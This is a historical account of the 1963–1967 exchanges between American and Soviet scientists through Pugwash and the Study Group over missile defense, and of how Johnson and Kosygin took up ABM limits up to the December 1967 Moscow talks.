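Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, belonged to neither camp. He published an article on missile defense in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1964, and had also written a paper on the subject for the council of the Federation of American Scientists. In letters in October 1963, Dyson and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, discussed whether the two countries could agree to do without defenses (Dyson and Meselson 1963). Dyson wrote that he had rejected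 the idea because he found it impossible, "not because I found it undesirable." He hoped instead that each side would learn not to be frightened by the other's defenses. If they could, the arms-race argument's premise about cautious planners would no longer hold. In *Weapons and Hope*, Dyson (1984) still placed the wise course somewhere between the arms controllers' world and one that relied on defenses.

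Meselson had just come back from the September 1963 Pugwash conference in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia. Soviet delegates there had proposed a minimum deterrent of a few long-range missiles, combined with missile defenses for cities. The proposal startled some of the Americans and was close to what Brennan later recommended. Meselson wrote a two-page paper, drawing heavily on Dyson's analysis, to warn that Soviet defenses might provoke the United States into a very undesirable response. The Soviet physicist Lev Artsimovich was delighted with the paper but, like Dyson, doubted that people could be talked out of protecting their homes. Soviet scientists had thus heard the argument a year before Wiesner and York published it in *Scientific American*.

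## The first exchanges with Soviet scientists, 1964

In January 1964, four months after the Dubrovnik conference, Americans presented the case against missile defense to the Soviet side in three settings. On 16 January William Foster, now director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised it over lunch with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, quotes Dobrynin's memoirs, in which Foster argues that both countries could feasibly give up building a major ABM system. At the Geneva disarmament conference, American diplomats proposed a verified freeze on offensive and defensive strategic nuclear vehicles, which would have stopped further deployment of interceptors. The scientists tried to make the case at the twelfth Pugwash conference, which opened on 27 January at Udaipur, in northwestern India.

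The Soviet Foreign Ministry kept track of such approaches. In his memoir, *On Libya Antimissile defense*, Timerbaev (2023), a diplomat there, describes how the head of his division had him collect them. Foster's talk with Dobrynin seems to have been the first. Others were made to a deputy foreign minister and to well-known Soviet scholars who took part in Pugwash. A Soviet official who understood the argument a year or two later could have learned it from any of these people, so the scientists' own contribution is hard to isolate.

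### The paper at Udaipur

Pugwash's newsletter for April 1964 records that 56 participants and 10 observers from 25 countries attended the conference, which ended on 1 February. They all stayed at the Lake Palace Hotel, on an island. Mikhail Millionshchikov led the Soviet group. He had recently taken over from Vladimir Kirillin, who gave up his Pugwash duties because of the pressure of other work.

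Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann brought a paper on missile defense and the arms race to the conference. Ruina had recently run the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon office that paid for much of the country's long-range research on missile defense. Gell-Mann was a theoretical physicist at the California Institute of Technology who won the Nobel Prize five years later. Accounts of the conference usually credit only these two, but in an October 1997 interview Gell-Mann named a third author, the economist Carl Kaysen, who in 1964 had just left his White House post as deputy to the national security adviser.

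Gell-Mann had spent part of the two previous summers working on missile defense. In *Anti-ballistic missiles and strategy*, he recalled that he and his colleagues summarized their conclusions in a secret report in 1963 and made the mistake of including estimates of the numbers of nuclear weapons. Those estimates caused the report to be classified so highly that very few American officials read it. A paper for a conference with Soviet delegates had to leave out such figures, so it could reach more readers.

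The paper dealt with the dangers of putting ABM systems around large cities. *Arms Control Physics*, a 1989 article by von Hippel, a physicist who had negotiated with Soviet scientists, summarizes what the Americans told their Soviet colleagues in 1964. They said that ABM systems would not work against a determined opponent and that deploying them would set off a race between offense and defense, and they proposed a treaty to limit such systems. Von Hippel does not name the Udaipur paper, but his summary agrees with Gell-Mann's description of it.

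The Americans also seem to have relied on exchange ratios, since Millionshchikov complained about them. An exchange ratio compares what a defender pays to stop one more warhead with what an attacker pays to add one. Suppose the interceptors and radars needed to stop a warhead cost $3 million and the warhead costs $1 million. An attacker can then cancel a $3 billion defense for $1 billion, leaving the defender no safer. If the costs were reversed, the same reasoning would favor building the defense. The case against missile defense therefore depended on an estimate of these costs, and the Soviet scientists had only the Americans' word for it.

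The proposal for a treaty was the boldest part. Freeman Dyson had dismissed a mutual agreement to go without defenses as impossible three months earlier, and Matthew Meselson's paper at the time of Dubrovnik had mainly been a warning about how the United States might react. At Udaipur, Americans proposed an agreement directly to people who could take the idea to the Soviet government.

As a courtesy, the Americans showed their paper to the Soviet delegation before circulating it. According to Gell-Mann's *Meeting Millionshchikov*, the two groups had breakfast outdoors beside the lake the next morning, and nobody spoke until they had finished their coffee. Millionshchikov then cited Niels Bohr's remark that in the present state of physics a theory had to be crazy to be correct, and said the American paper amply met that requirement.

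People recognized him in the streets of Moscow, he said, and asked what Soviet scientists could do to protect them from American missiles. He told them not to worry, because Soviet science would build a system that would let them sleep at night. Now, he said, the Americans, with their arithmetic from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, wanted him to tell these people that they should have no defense. If the Soviet government adopted such a policy, he said, "it would not receive a single vote at the next election." Because Soviet elections offered voters only one candidate, the Americans covered their mouths to hide their laughter. The talk continued in this way without result.

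### The Soviet objections

The Soviet argument for missile defense was chiefly moral: a government exists to protect its people, and an interceptor kills nobody unless someone else has already attacked. Timerbaev sums up the Soviet leaders' view as "defense is good, offense is evil" and calls it naively simple, but it was also sincere and widely held. When the Foreign Ministry later asked for a study of limits on ABM systems, Aleksandr Shchukin, an academician and one of the chief thinkers behind the Soviet program, repeatedly called Timerbaev to the Kremlin to ask how anyone could forbid defense.

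The Americans answered that a weapon should be judged by what it leads the other side to do. If an interceptor around Moscow causes the United States to aim three more warheads at the city, the people who live there are worse off, whatever the interceptor's builders intended. A Soviet listener could accept this reasoning and still reject the conclusion, because the interceptor was real and under Soviet control, while the Americans were only predicting that their own country would add the warheads.

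Memories of the Second World War strengthened the refusal. Germany had signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union in 1939, then invaded in June 1941 and caught the Soviet forces badly unprepared. About 27 million Soviet citizens died in the war. In Gell-Mann's account of the breakfast, Millionshchikov did not mention the war, but many of the Muscovites he described had lived through air raids and had seen the German army come within a few miles of their city. Americans, whose cities had never been bombed, were asking them to leave the capital open to attack and trust that fear would restrain the enemy.

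The memory was a poor guide to defense against hydrogen bombs, since stopping part of an attack was no longer enough to save a city. It was a much stronger argument against relying on trust, because the Americans' scheme required each country to believe that the other would remain deterred. Soviet leaders had once staked their country's safety on a similar belief about Hitler.

Another objection was that limiting defenses made no sense without also limiting offensive weapons. In 1964 the United States had several times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union. In Pugwash's July newsletter, the British science journalist John Maddox discussed the American proposal at Geneva to freeze both offensive and defensive weapons. He called the Soviet response lukewarm and thought the reason obvious, since a freeze would have made the American lead permanent. A treaty on ABM systems alone would also have left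 that lead in place, and it would have restricted the one field in which Soviet leaders believed they were ahead.

Strategically, though, the Soviet Union had more to gain from such a treaty than the United States. Its retaliatory force was smaller and therefore more vulnerable to a thin defense, so an American ABM system would have threatened it long before a Soviet system threatened the American force. The objection makes better sense as a bargaining position: if the Americans wanted limits on defense, they should accept limits on the missiles in which they led. Moscow officially adopted this condition two years later.

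Millionshchikov also had little room to agree in public that missile defense was futile, because he would have been contradicting his own defense minister. The CIA's *Soviet Statements on Strategic Defensive Missile Systems* (1967), a secret compilation for American officials, shows how far his government had publicly committed itself to missile defense. In October 1961 the defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told a party congress that the problem of destroying missiles in flight had been solved. Khrushchev told American journalists in July 1962 that Soviet interceptors could hit a fly in space. On 7 November 1963, less than three months before Udaipur, the army paraded a missile that Western analysts called Griffon through Red Square, and the radio announcer said it could destroy any modern means of attack from air or space.

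### The nuclear umbrella

The American paper also clashed with the Soviet Union's official plan for disarmament. In March 1962 Soviet diplomats had presented a draft treaty at Geneva under which all countries would scrap their nuclear missiles and bombers in the first of three stages. Western governments objected that a country that hid a few missiles would then dominate everyone else. In September Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, offered a partial concession at the United Nations, proposing that the two great powers each keep a small, agreed number of ICBMs on their own territory until the end of the second stage. A year later he extended this to the end of the third. Soviet spokesmen called the remaining missiles a "nuclear umbrella," which Western specialists recognized as a minimum deterrent.

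Maddox had little doubt that the Geneva discussions had inspired Gromyko's change, and noted that ideas at Pugwash and Geneva were very similar. Two British participants had discussed the same negotiations at Pugwash conferences: Patrick Blackett at Cambridge in 1962 and Philip Noel-Baker at Dubrovnik in 1963.

Gromyko's plan let both countries keep missile interceptors along with the ICBMs. The combination seemed natural to the Soviets because the ICBMs would deter cheating, and the interceptors would protect cities against the few missiles that a cheater might have hidden or a third country might fire.

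The Americans saw small missile forces and missile defenses as the worst possible combination, because interceptors could stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. Neither country could rely on the small "umbrella" force it would keep under Gromyko's proposal, and each would have a motive to strike first or secretly build more missiles. An academician who took the proposal seriously therefore had a reason, based on Soviet policy, to reconsider the American paper, and could do so without giving up his government's stated aim of disarmament.

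### Twelve days in June

The conference at Udaipur lasted six days, and missile defense was one of many subjects. The Study Group gave the same people much more time. Its first session ran from 7 June (8 June according to the Pugwash newsletter) to 19 June in Massachusetts, first at Endicott House, a country estate in Dedham, and then at Harvard.

The five Soviet participants were Millionshchikov; Vasilii Emelyanov, who had taken part in the 1960 talks in Moscow; Leonid Sedov, a specialist in fluid mechanics; Nikolai Talensky, a major general whom the newsletter lists as a professor; and Vladimir Pavlichenko, who had watched the first Pugwash conference for the KGB. Nine Americans attended throughout, including Paul Doty, Kaysen, George Kistiakowsky, Donald Brennan and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and later Nixon's national security adviser. Ruina, Wiesner and three others came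 for shorter periods. Two of the three men who, according to Gell-Mann, wrote the Udaipur paper thus had a second chance to argue it with Millionshchikov.

The Americans did not all argue the same side. The Soviet visitors could also hear from Brennan, who would soon recommend large defenses for both countries, although the surviving accounts do not include his remarks.

The newsletter describes the problems discussed as mainly technological. The co-chairmen, Millionshchikov and Doty, said afterwards that the two sides had reached a much better understanding on a number of issues. The CIA's compilation is less encouraging. According to its summary for 1964, Soviet delegates told the Study Group that their government was firmly committed to ABM systems and that "the defense can catch up with the offense." The summary does not name the speakers or explain how the agency obtained these off-the-record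 remarks.

The agency also noted that around this time a Soviet scientist spoke of tests in late 1962 in which interceptors had hit about 70 percent of their targets. Even if the figure was right, a system that performed as well in war would let through about 30 of every 100 warheads. The testers also knew the targets' paths, so their success is weak evidence of how the system would perform against warheads accompanied by decoys and chaff.

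Soviet commanders were meanwhile pressing their leaders to build missile defenses. In January 1967 General Pavel Batov told the American army attaché in Moscow that the high command had recommended deployment three or four years earlier, which puts its advice in 1963 or early 1964. Another general told the attaché that month that deployment had been under way for two to three years. The American scientists were therefore trying to stop a deployment that the Soviet government had just approved or was about to approve.

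### "Not so crazy"

That summer Gell-Mann went to a particle physics conference at Dubna, the Soviet research center north of Moscow. He was sitting alone in the cafeteria, trying to work out the meaning of a surprising experiment that James Cronin and Val Fitch had just reported, when he noticed a stout man going from table to table. The man was Millionshchikov, Gell-Mann recalled in *Millionshchikov's message to me*. He sat down and asked whether Gell-Mann remembered the paper in India and what Millionshchikov had said about it. Gell-Mann replied that he would never forget Millionshchikov calling it completely crazy. "Well, it's not so crazy," Millionshchikov said, and then he got up and left.

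Gell-Mann concluded that Millionshchikov had made the trip only to deliver this message, and that somebody had managed to get the American ideas into the Soviet establishment. His account is the most vivid evidence that any Soviet participant changed his mind in 1964. But Gell-Mann was one of the men who had tried to persuade the Soviets, and he was speaking 33 years later about a conversation that nobody else is known to have heard.

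Gell-Mann's memory for dates was uneven. *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems* puts the summit at Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1965, but it took place in June 1967. The date of the Dubna story is more secure, because the Cronin and Fitch experiment was the big news in particle physics in the summer of 1964. The inference about why Millionshchikov made the trip is weaker. He did not work on particle physics and had no part in the program that Gell-Mann could see, but a vice president of the Academy needed no special reason to attend a large international meeting an easy drive from Moscow.

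If Millionshchikov had changed his mind, it is hard to say why. The June session is an obvious candidate, since he spent twelve days there with some of the best-informed opponents of missile defense in the United States, but the delegates he led were still defending the official position. Gell-Mann's *A meeting in Moscow* describes another encounter, in which Doty, Kistiakowsky and Kaysen discussed ABM systems with a group of senior Soviet scientists and, Gell-Mann thought, one member of the Politburo. He gave no date, but he told the story straight after the one about Dubna and seemed to place the visit a year before Glassboro, which he had misdated. The meeting may have come too late to explain anything Millionshchikov said that summer.

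He may also have changed his mind less than Gell-Mann supposed. At breakfast in Udaipur he spoke in front of his own delegation, and Gell-Mann thought most of its members were afraid to speak. He had no such audience at Dubna. He could have had doubts in January that he did not voice, or at Dubna he could have been passing on a cautious signal from officials who had by then received Foster's proposal. In either case, his two remarks would differ more because of what he was free to say than because the American scientists had persuaded him.

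The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, treats the episode as a real change of view. He argues that foreign scientists and activists supplied a closed society with information and ideas, and that at times this played a crucial role in moderating Soviet policy. Millionshchikov is his best example, on missile defense, of a prominent Soviet scientist who came to accept the American position. Evangelista relies largely on American participants' memories, and attaches particular importance to the smaller meetings between the conferences, where the Americans could return to the argument after a first refusal. The sequence from January to the summer fits his reading, but it does not show that Millionshchikov told anyone in the government what he told Gell-Mann. What Millionshchikov said in Moscow in December 1967 also has to be considered.

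### Two physicists in the Academy

Millionshchikov's opinion mattered because his office made him hard for Soviet leaders to dismiss as a pacifist or an amateur, though they could still ignore him. He was the Soviet Academy of Sciences' vice president for applied physics and mathematics, the fields on which radar, computing and rocketry depended. The Academy was a state body that ran most of the country's basic research. He was also a deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, where the Soviet atomic bomb project had begun. Gell-Mann remembered him as a man in good standing with the party, who could talk when his colleagues could not.

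Lev Artsimovich had greater standing as a scientist. He directed the Soviet controlled fusion program, also at the Kurchatov Institute, and headed the Academy's physics division. He had welcomed Meselson's paper after Dubrovnik, despite some doubts, so at least one leading Soviet physicist was open to the American argument before anyone presented it at Udaipur.

Neither man was responsible for the ABM system. Its designers worked in the defense industry, and the high command sent its recommendation to the party leaders through the defense minister. The two physicists understood the technology and had no stake in the program, so they could offer those leaders a second opinion. According to von Hippel, they did so and helped change their government's position. Von Hippel did not take part in 1964, and his only source for the claim is a footnote by Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat,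 published twenty years after the events.

### Karlovy Vary and General Talensky

The thirteenth Pugwash conference met in September at Karlovy Vary, a spa town in Czechoslovakia. According to the July newsletter, people with experience of the argument were to convene the groups where it was likely to come up. Artsimovich, Bernard Feld and the Swedish scientist Arne Engström had the group on current proposals for arms limitation. Talensky, Franklin Long and the British physicist Brian Flowers had the group on comprehensive disarmament, whose topics included the nuclear umbrella. Wiesner was a convener of the group on collective security, which covered NATO's proposed nuclear force. The quarrel over that force drew most of the attention in Washington afterwards.

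A month later Talensky defended ABM systems in an article in *Mezhdunarodnaya Zhizn*, a Moscow foreign affairs journal, although he had by then spent twelve days with the American opponents of missile defense.

He wrote that new weapons have often been most effective when they first appeared, because people later found ways to counter them. A sound military system combines attack and defense, and he saw no reason why nuclear missiles should be an exception. In the CIA's translation, he then argues that an effective defense only adds to the security of a peace-loving country and, together with nuclear missiles, helps to restrain an aggressor. He adds that only a country unwilling to give up aggressive policies would be unhappy about such a defense.

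Talensky's most serious argument was that a state relying only on the threat of retaliation depends on the goodwill and intentions of its opponent, which he called "a highly subjective and indefinite factor." A defense would let it depend more on its own efforts. Brennan later based his case for defending people on a similar concern, and the American arms controllers never had a complete answer to it. They could only reply that a state could not escape this dependence, because an opponent determined to restore its threat could always add warheads.

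The historical argument was weaker. In the same month, *Scientific American* published Wiesner and York's article on why hydrogen bombs had broken the old pattern, so two members of the June session were contradicting each other in print in their own countries. Talensky also assumed that everyone could tell a peace-loving state from an aggressive one. An American general could have made the same argument for the United States, and each side would then have built defenses as well as missiles to defeat the other side's defenses.

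Talensky had once thought differently. Time's *Russia Don't Shoot* quotes an earlier article in which he wrote that there was no practical way to repulse a nuclear rocket attack, and that a nuclear war would kill at least 500 to 600 million people. He also wrote that the victim of a surprise attack could still strike back, which was close to the American scientists' view of deterrence. In 1960 Soviet leaders said publicly that nothing could stop a ballistic missile, but from the autumn of 1961 they said that their scientists had solved the problem. Talensky's opinion changed with theirs, so his later article is better evidence of what the government was willing to have said in public than of what he thought of the discussions in Massachusetts.

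Khrushchev fell from power on 14 October. On 7 November his successors paraded a new and much larger interceptor, known in the West as Galosh, through Red Square for the first time. Moscow radio said the interceptor could destroy any ballistic missile far from the place it was defending.

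## Governments take up the question, 1965 to autumn 1967

Khrushchev's successors were at first willing to deal with Washington. In January 1965 Lyndon Johnson said publicly that he hoped they would visit the United States, and on 1 February they invited him to the Soviet Union. Within days Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam while Alexei Kosygin, the new Soviet premier, was visiting Hanoi. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, mobs acting under official guidance attacked the American embassy in Moscow on 9 February and again on 4 March. By August the American ambassador was reporting a Soviet "freeze" on relations, which continued through 1966.

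The freeze affected Soviet scientists directly, because they could meet Americans only with the party's approval. The Study Group seems to have held no full session between June 1964 and 28 December 1967. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* records three days of talks in Moscow beginning on that later date. Pugwash continued to hold its larger conferences, including one in Venice in April 1965, two months after the bombing began, and early in 1967 it was planning smaller meetings in Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia. The two sides therefore stayed in touch, but for more than three years they had few chances to argue about missile defense at length and off the record. The undated Moscow meeting that Gell-Mann remembered may have been one of those chances.

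The Soviet government made exceptions to the freeze when it saw a strong national interest, as it did for negotiations on the treaty banning nuclear weapons from outer space and for missile defense. Timerbaev writes that on 18 March 1966 Moscow told Ambassador Dobrynin to sound out the Americans on limiting ABM systems together with offensive strategic weapons. Dobrynin went to William Foster, who had urged him over lunch two years earlier to give up ABM systems. Foster was unenthusiastic about combining the two subjects. Soviet and American scientists were seeing little of each other by then, so fresh persuasion by American scientists probably did not prompt the Soviet approach, though what Soviet scientists had heard in 1964 may have contributed to it.

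### The choice before Johnson

Three developments made the American decision on missile defense urgent in 1966. McNamara listed them for Johnson on 2 December in a draft memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966). The Soviet Union was adding protected ICBMs faster than American intelligence had forecast. It had also begun deploying an ABM system around Moscow, and perhaps a second type elsewhere. China had launched a nuclear-armed missile with a range of 400 miles.

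McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, debated missile defense before Johnson in Austin, Texas, on 6 December. No scientist attended, according to the *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966). General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Chiefs, asked for a Nike-X defense of 25 cities, which would cost $10 billion over ten years and might save 30 to 50 million lives.

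McNamara replied by describing how that defense would look to a Soviet planner. If the United States built it, the Soviet Union did not respond, and the United States then struck first, the Soviet Union would lose 70 million people and the United States only 15 million. To restore their deterrent, Soviet planners would have to be able to kill about 80 million Americans even after such a strike. They would add weapons until they could, and the United States would then expand its defenses and its offensive forces. He expected two decades of this to cost each country $30 billion to $40 billion and leave neither better off.

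This was Wiesner and York's arms-race argument with casualty estimates added. McNamara did not need Pugwash to learn it, because his own department's studies supported it.

The Chiefs disputed its main premise about how the Soviet Union would respond. Wheeler said nobody could predict that response with confidence. If the Soviets turned to multiple warheads, each warhead would have to be smaller, and the Soviets would have new doubts about hitting their targets. General Harold Johnson of the Army thought there were limits on what the Soviet Union could do. McNamara cited an Air Force study and a national intelligence estimate, which both indicated that the Soviet Union would have to respond.

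Later in the meeting, General John McConnell of the Air Force undercut the Chiefs' case while asking for a new ICBM. He said that spending $2.5 million on offense could force the Soviets to spend $80 million on defense. McNamara pointed out that he had been saying the same thing about ABM systems.

Johnson kept asking for a middle course. McNamara told him that about 40 percent of Congress would strongly favor deployment and 25 percent would oppose it, and that a president who refused would have great trouble explaining why he was denying Americans protection. As a fallback, McNamara suggested a limited system that could protect American ICBM silos and stop an accidental launch, a small Soviet attack meant as blackmail, or a Chinese attack after 1975. Meanwhile, the government could find out whether Moscow would negotiate a freeze.

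### The science advisers' counsel

On 4 January 1967, Johnson heard from every man who had served as a president's full-time science adviser since 1957. James Killian and George Kistiakowsky had advised Eisenhower, Wiesner had advised Kennedy, and Donald Hornig was advising Johnson. York also attended. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, who had gone to the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow, wrote the White House minutes, *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967).

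McNamara set out three options:

| Option | Estimated cost | Support at the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| No deployment for now | None beyond continued research | Kistiakowsky, Wiesner, York |
| Thin system | $4.2 billion, which McNamara expected to run 25 to 50 percent higher | General Alfred Gruenther; Killian and Hornig only under certain conditions |
| Nike-X around 25 cities | $13 billion, which McNamara expected to reach $20 billion, and $40 billion over ten years | Joint Chiefs |

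All five scientists opposed a defense against a full Soviet attack. Wiesner said that if both countries deployed ABM systems, more people would die in a war, because each side would overbuild its offensive forces in response. He cited Soviet air defenses, which had helped cause the expansion of the American bomber force. York agreed because he did not expect an American system to be the last move in the arms race.

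The advisers disagreed about the thin system. Kistiakowsky thought that pressure to enlarge it would be irresistible, and that China could get around it by firing from submarines or exploding a dirty bomb off the coast. Wiesner thought ordinary deterrence would work against China, since 4 percent of the B-52 bombers could cause 150 to 200 million Chinese casualties. Killian would accept a thin system if politics required one, and thought it might give the United States an advantage in negotiations. Hornig would lean toward one if it helped win a freeze.

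In Rostow's minutes, Johnson's advisers spent at least as much time on how the Soviet Union would respond to an ABM system as on whether the system would work. An essay in The New York Review of Books gives a simpler account, in which Johnson asked in 1967 whether it would work and the best-qualified people told him no. The minutes record the advisers' own analysis of Soviet behavior but nothing that any of them had heard from a Soviet scientist, although Kistiakowsky and Wiesner had both attended the Study Group's 1964 session. Rostow was summarizing, and may have left such remarks out.

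Johnson summed up by saying that the Chiefs wanted a full system and the scientists wanted none, but that if there had to be one it should be thin, because a thin system might help in negotiations. McNamara agreed that it might help, but warned that "once you start you are pregnant" and that it would be almost impossible to stop.

### The offer to Moscow

Six days later, in his State of the Union message, Johnson asked Congress to fund a limited defense and said he would not need to deploy it if the two countries could agree to curb the arms race. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had been pressing for such an agreement. Dobrynin had already told Llewellyn Thompson, who was about to become U.S. ambassador in Moscow, that the Soviet government was interested.

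On 18 January Dobrynin delivered a message from Moscow that the Soviet government would consider an understanding on missile defense, together with limits on offensive weapons and "in close association" with general and complete disarmament. The last condition made the offer nearly meaningless, since nobody expected general disarmament soon. In his Russian memoir, *Об СНВ. Об Африке. О жизни. Воспоминания дипломата* (Назаркин 2024), Nazarkin paraphrases the message as thanks for the proposal, which was worth thinking about, but not yet. He adds that the Soviet side softened its position in the first half of 1967.

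On 27 January, Thompson handed Foreign Minister Gromyko a personal letter from President Johnson to Premier Kosygin. Johnson warned that a Soviet ABM system would probably lead both countries to add weapons without making either much safer. Americans had made this argument at Udaipur three years earlier, and Johnson was now making it on the advice of his own arms control agency. Thompson also delivered a statement accepting that talks should cover offensive and defensive weapons together, a combination Foster had received coolly ten months earlier.

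Kosygin publicly rejected the argument at a news conference in London on 9 February, saying that a defensive system "is not a cause of the arms race" and that it helped to prevent deaths. The agency's historians concluded that he did not seem to understand how ABM systems could be destabilizing. But his government had already said privately that it would discuss limits, and on 28 February he wrote to Johnson that he was prepared to exchange views on both kinds of weapon. His remarks in London are therefore better evidence of the public Soviet position than of what he was willing to negotiate.

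Gromyko then gave Thompson an oral statement accusing the United States of using "stability" as an excuse to preserve the existing strategic situation. He argued that when one side rapidly accumulates offensive missiles, the other has to strengthen its defenses, and the first then uses those defenses to justify building still more missiles. Johnson had described much the same cycle, but starting with Soviet interceptors rather than American missiles. Gromyko wanted to cut offensive forces on both sides to strictly limited numbers, which recalled his earlier proposal for a nuclear umbrella.

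Washington had not settled what it would propose. In March the Joint Chiefs opposed giving up the option of an ABM system and any limit on MIRV or other missile improvements. They also doubted that the United States could verify compliance with a broad agreement using its own satellites and other sensors. Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, thought a freeze would favor the United States because it was ahead in ICBMs, which was what Gromyko had complained about. The officials decided to ask for talks anyway. Thompson proposed on 23 March that they open in Moscow on 12 April, and the Soviet government did not reply.

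Meanwhile, American officials were explaining the drawbacks of missile defense to their allies. In the *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967), an American speaker told NATO representatives that a fully effective ABM system would also need better air defenses and, as Wiesner and York had argued, more shelters.

### Glassboro

Soviet premier Kosygin came to the United States in June 1967 for a United Nations session on the Arab-Israeli war. He and Johnson met on 23 and 25 June at a state college in Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch, McNamara explained to Kosygin why missile defenses were destabilizing. A caption in the National Security Archive's *strategic stability during middle cold war* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused."

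The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's account is less gentle. McNamara explained the cycle of action and reaction in detail, and Johnson offered to send him to Moscow, Paris or Geneva at any time to continue the discussion. Kosygin was unprepared and said he would have to consult Moscow. McNamara's claim that offensive weapons gave more for the money than defensive ones shocked Kosygin, who apparently did not follow the explanation. Kosygin insisted that any talks cover both offensive and defensive weapons. The agency's historians judged that the episode made a bad impression on the Soviets.

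Millionshchikov had mocked the same kind of arithmetic at Udaipur, and Kosygin may have found it just as repellent. Ignorance only partly explains Kosygin's response. His foreign minister had answered the American argument about stability in some detail four months earlier, and Kosygin's demand for a combined negotiation was his government's settled position.

Kosygin also had other reasons to put off official talks on missile defense, including the Vietnam War, which had already kept the scientists apart. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* records that he wanted to discuss the Middle East and Vietnam first because both had a direct bearing on arms. When Johnson said he was under pressure to spend $40 billion on ABM systems, Kosygin replied that he did not see how the United States could cut military spending while the war in Vietnam was costing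 it up to $20 billion a year.

### A thin system against China

China had tested a thermonuclear weapon on 17 June, six days before the summit began. A congressional committee estimated that China could have ICBMs by the early 1970s and noted that the United States had no effective defense against even a small attack. With no date for talks in sight, the Johnson administration decided to deploy a missile defense.

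The arms control agency warned that the decision would make the arms race harder to control, set back efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, endanger the Limited Test Ban Treaty and weaken the American case for further limits on testing. After losing that argument, it tried to limit the damage. On its advice, and over the Chiefs' objections, the government told several allies, India and the Soviet Union about the decision in advance. Thompson gave Gromyko a copy of McNamara's speech and said again that the United States wanted talks.

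McNamara delivered the speech on 18 September. He spent most of it arguing against the kind of defense the Chiefs wanted. The Soviet ABM system did not threaten the American deterrent, he said, because American missiles and bombers carried penetration aids, and the United States could answer a larger Soviet system by adding offensive weapons. He then announced a light ABM system to defend against a possible Chinese attack in the mid-1970s. It would also help protect ICBM silos against a Soviet attack and cities against an accidental launch. A later statement (LBJ Library, 2025) named the "Chinese-oriented" system Sentinel.

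China's progress was a real concern, but it only partly explains the decision. McNamara had proposed much the same system in Austin six months before the Chinese test, as a way out of a political dilemma, and defending against a Chinese attack was only one of its four purposes. In January he had called the case for it "marginal." The Chinese test strengthened that case, and Moscow's silence removed the main reason to wait.

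Johnson turned down the large defense that all five science advisers had opposed, although McNamara had opposed it before they spoke. Johnson approved the thin system against the advice of Kistiakowsky, Wiesner and York.

That autumn, officials were considering a State Department proposal to let each country keep up to 1,000 anti-missile launchers, five times the number the ABM Treaty later allowed. The government took no formal action on it.

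### Disagreement on the Soviet side

Pugwash held its annual conference at Ronneby, Sweden, from 3 to 8 September, shortly before McNamara's speech. Later accounts describe a Pugwash conference that year, presumably this one, at which a leading Soviet scientist favored limits on ABM systems and a Soviet military participant opposed them. The episode is poorly documented. If it happened as described, it was unusual, because Soviet delegates normally arrived with written directives and defended a single position. The Soviet government may have left the question open while it considered Johnson's offer, or it may have wanted foreigners to hear both views. Either explanation would suggest that Soviet delegates were now allowed to support limits.

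Andrei Sakharov's dissent is much clearer. He was the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and still worked at a secret weapons center some 300 miles from Moscow. In 1961, he had urged Khrushchev not to resume nuclear tests, and Khrushchev had answered that tests were needed to show that the United States could not intimidate the Soviet Union (von Hippel, 2017, *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*).

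In July 1967, the month after Glassboro, Sakharov sent the Soviet leadership a secret nine-page letter with two technical appendices. One of his two requests was that the Soviet Union accept what he called an American proposal for a moratorium on ABM systems. According to the American Institute of Physics' online exhibit *Quantum Cosmology and Personal Responsibility*, he argued that building such defenses would set off a new race in both defensive and offensive weapons and undermine the mutual deterrence that kept the peace.

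Sakharov's widow, Elena Bonner, wrote in *Sakharov's Advice on ABM Defense* (1999) that the moratorium he had in mind would have allowed a limited defense against one or a few missiles fired by an outlaw regime. She was writing to an American newspaper during a debate over amending the ABM Treaty to permit such a defense, so she had a reason to bring up the exception. One purpose of the system McNamara announced two months after Sakharov's letter was similar.

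Sakharov also asked permission to publish an article on the subject in the Soviet press. He hoped it would help Western scientists restrain their own "hawks," as he believed they had done before the 1963 test ban. The leaders told him that the article was "unsuitable for publication." There is no sign that they gave him a considered reply on the moratorium.

Sakharov did not belong to Pugwash or the Study Group, and the secrecy of his work kept him away from foreign conferences. At the weapons center, however, he could read Western journals, including the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which had published Freeman Dyson's article on missile defense in 1964. He could have read the American arguments in these journals or worked them out himself, since he understood the weapons as well as anyone in the Soviet Union. Because his letter was secret and his article unpublished, the American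 scientists he wanted to help could not have known in 1967 that he agreed with them.

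## The Moscow meeting of December 1967

In October 1967, the month after Robert McNamara announced the Sentinel system, Paul Doty wrote to him about an invitation from Moscow. A group of Americans had been invited to talks there from 28 to 30 December on how new offensive and defensive missiles would affect the strategic balance (Doty 1967). Doty had heard that Kosygin had cleared the idea. He had also heard that official talks probably could not start before the American presidential election of November 1968, but that scientists could begin private technical talks at once. Doty thought the visit worthwhile, though he admitted that the Americans could not be sure how their channel connected with decision-makers in Moscow.

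Doty also asked for a new contact at the Pentagon. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense who had advised the group, had died in a plane crash in July. Doty wanted a replacement so that meetings with the Soviets would be useful and would not harm American interests.

The two sides had met only briefly since 1965. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to the Study Group's papers lists a two-day visit to Moscow by Doty and Franklin Long in June 1965, Long's notes on another meeting there in the spring of 1966, and conversations with Millionshchikov and Vladimir Pavlichenko in April 1967.

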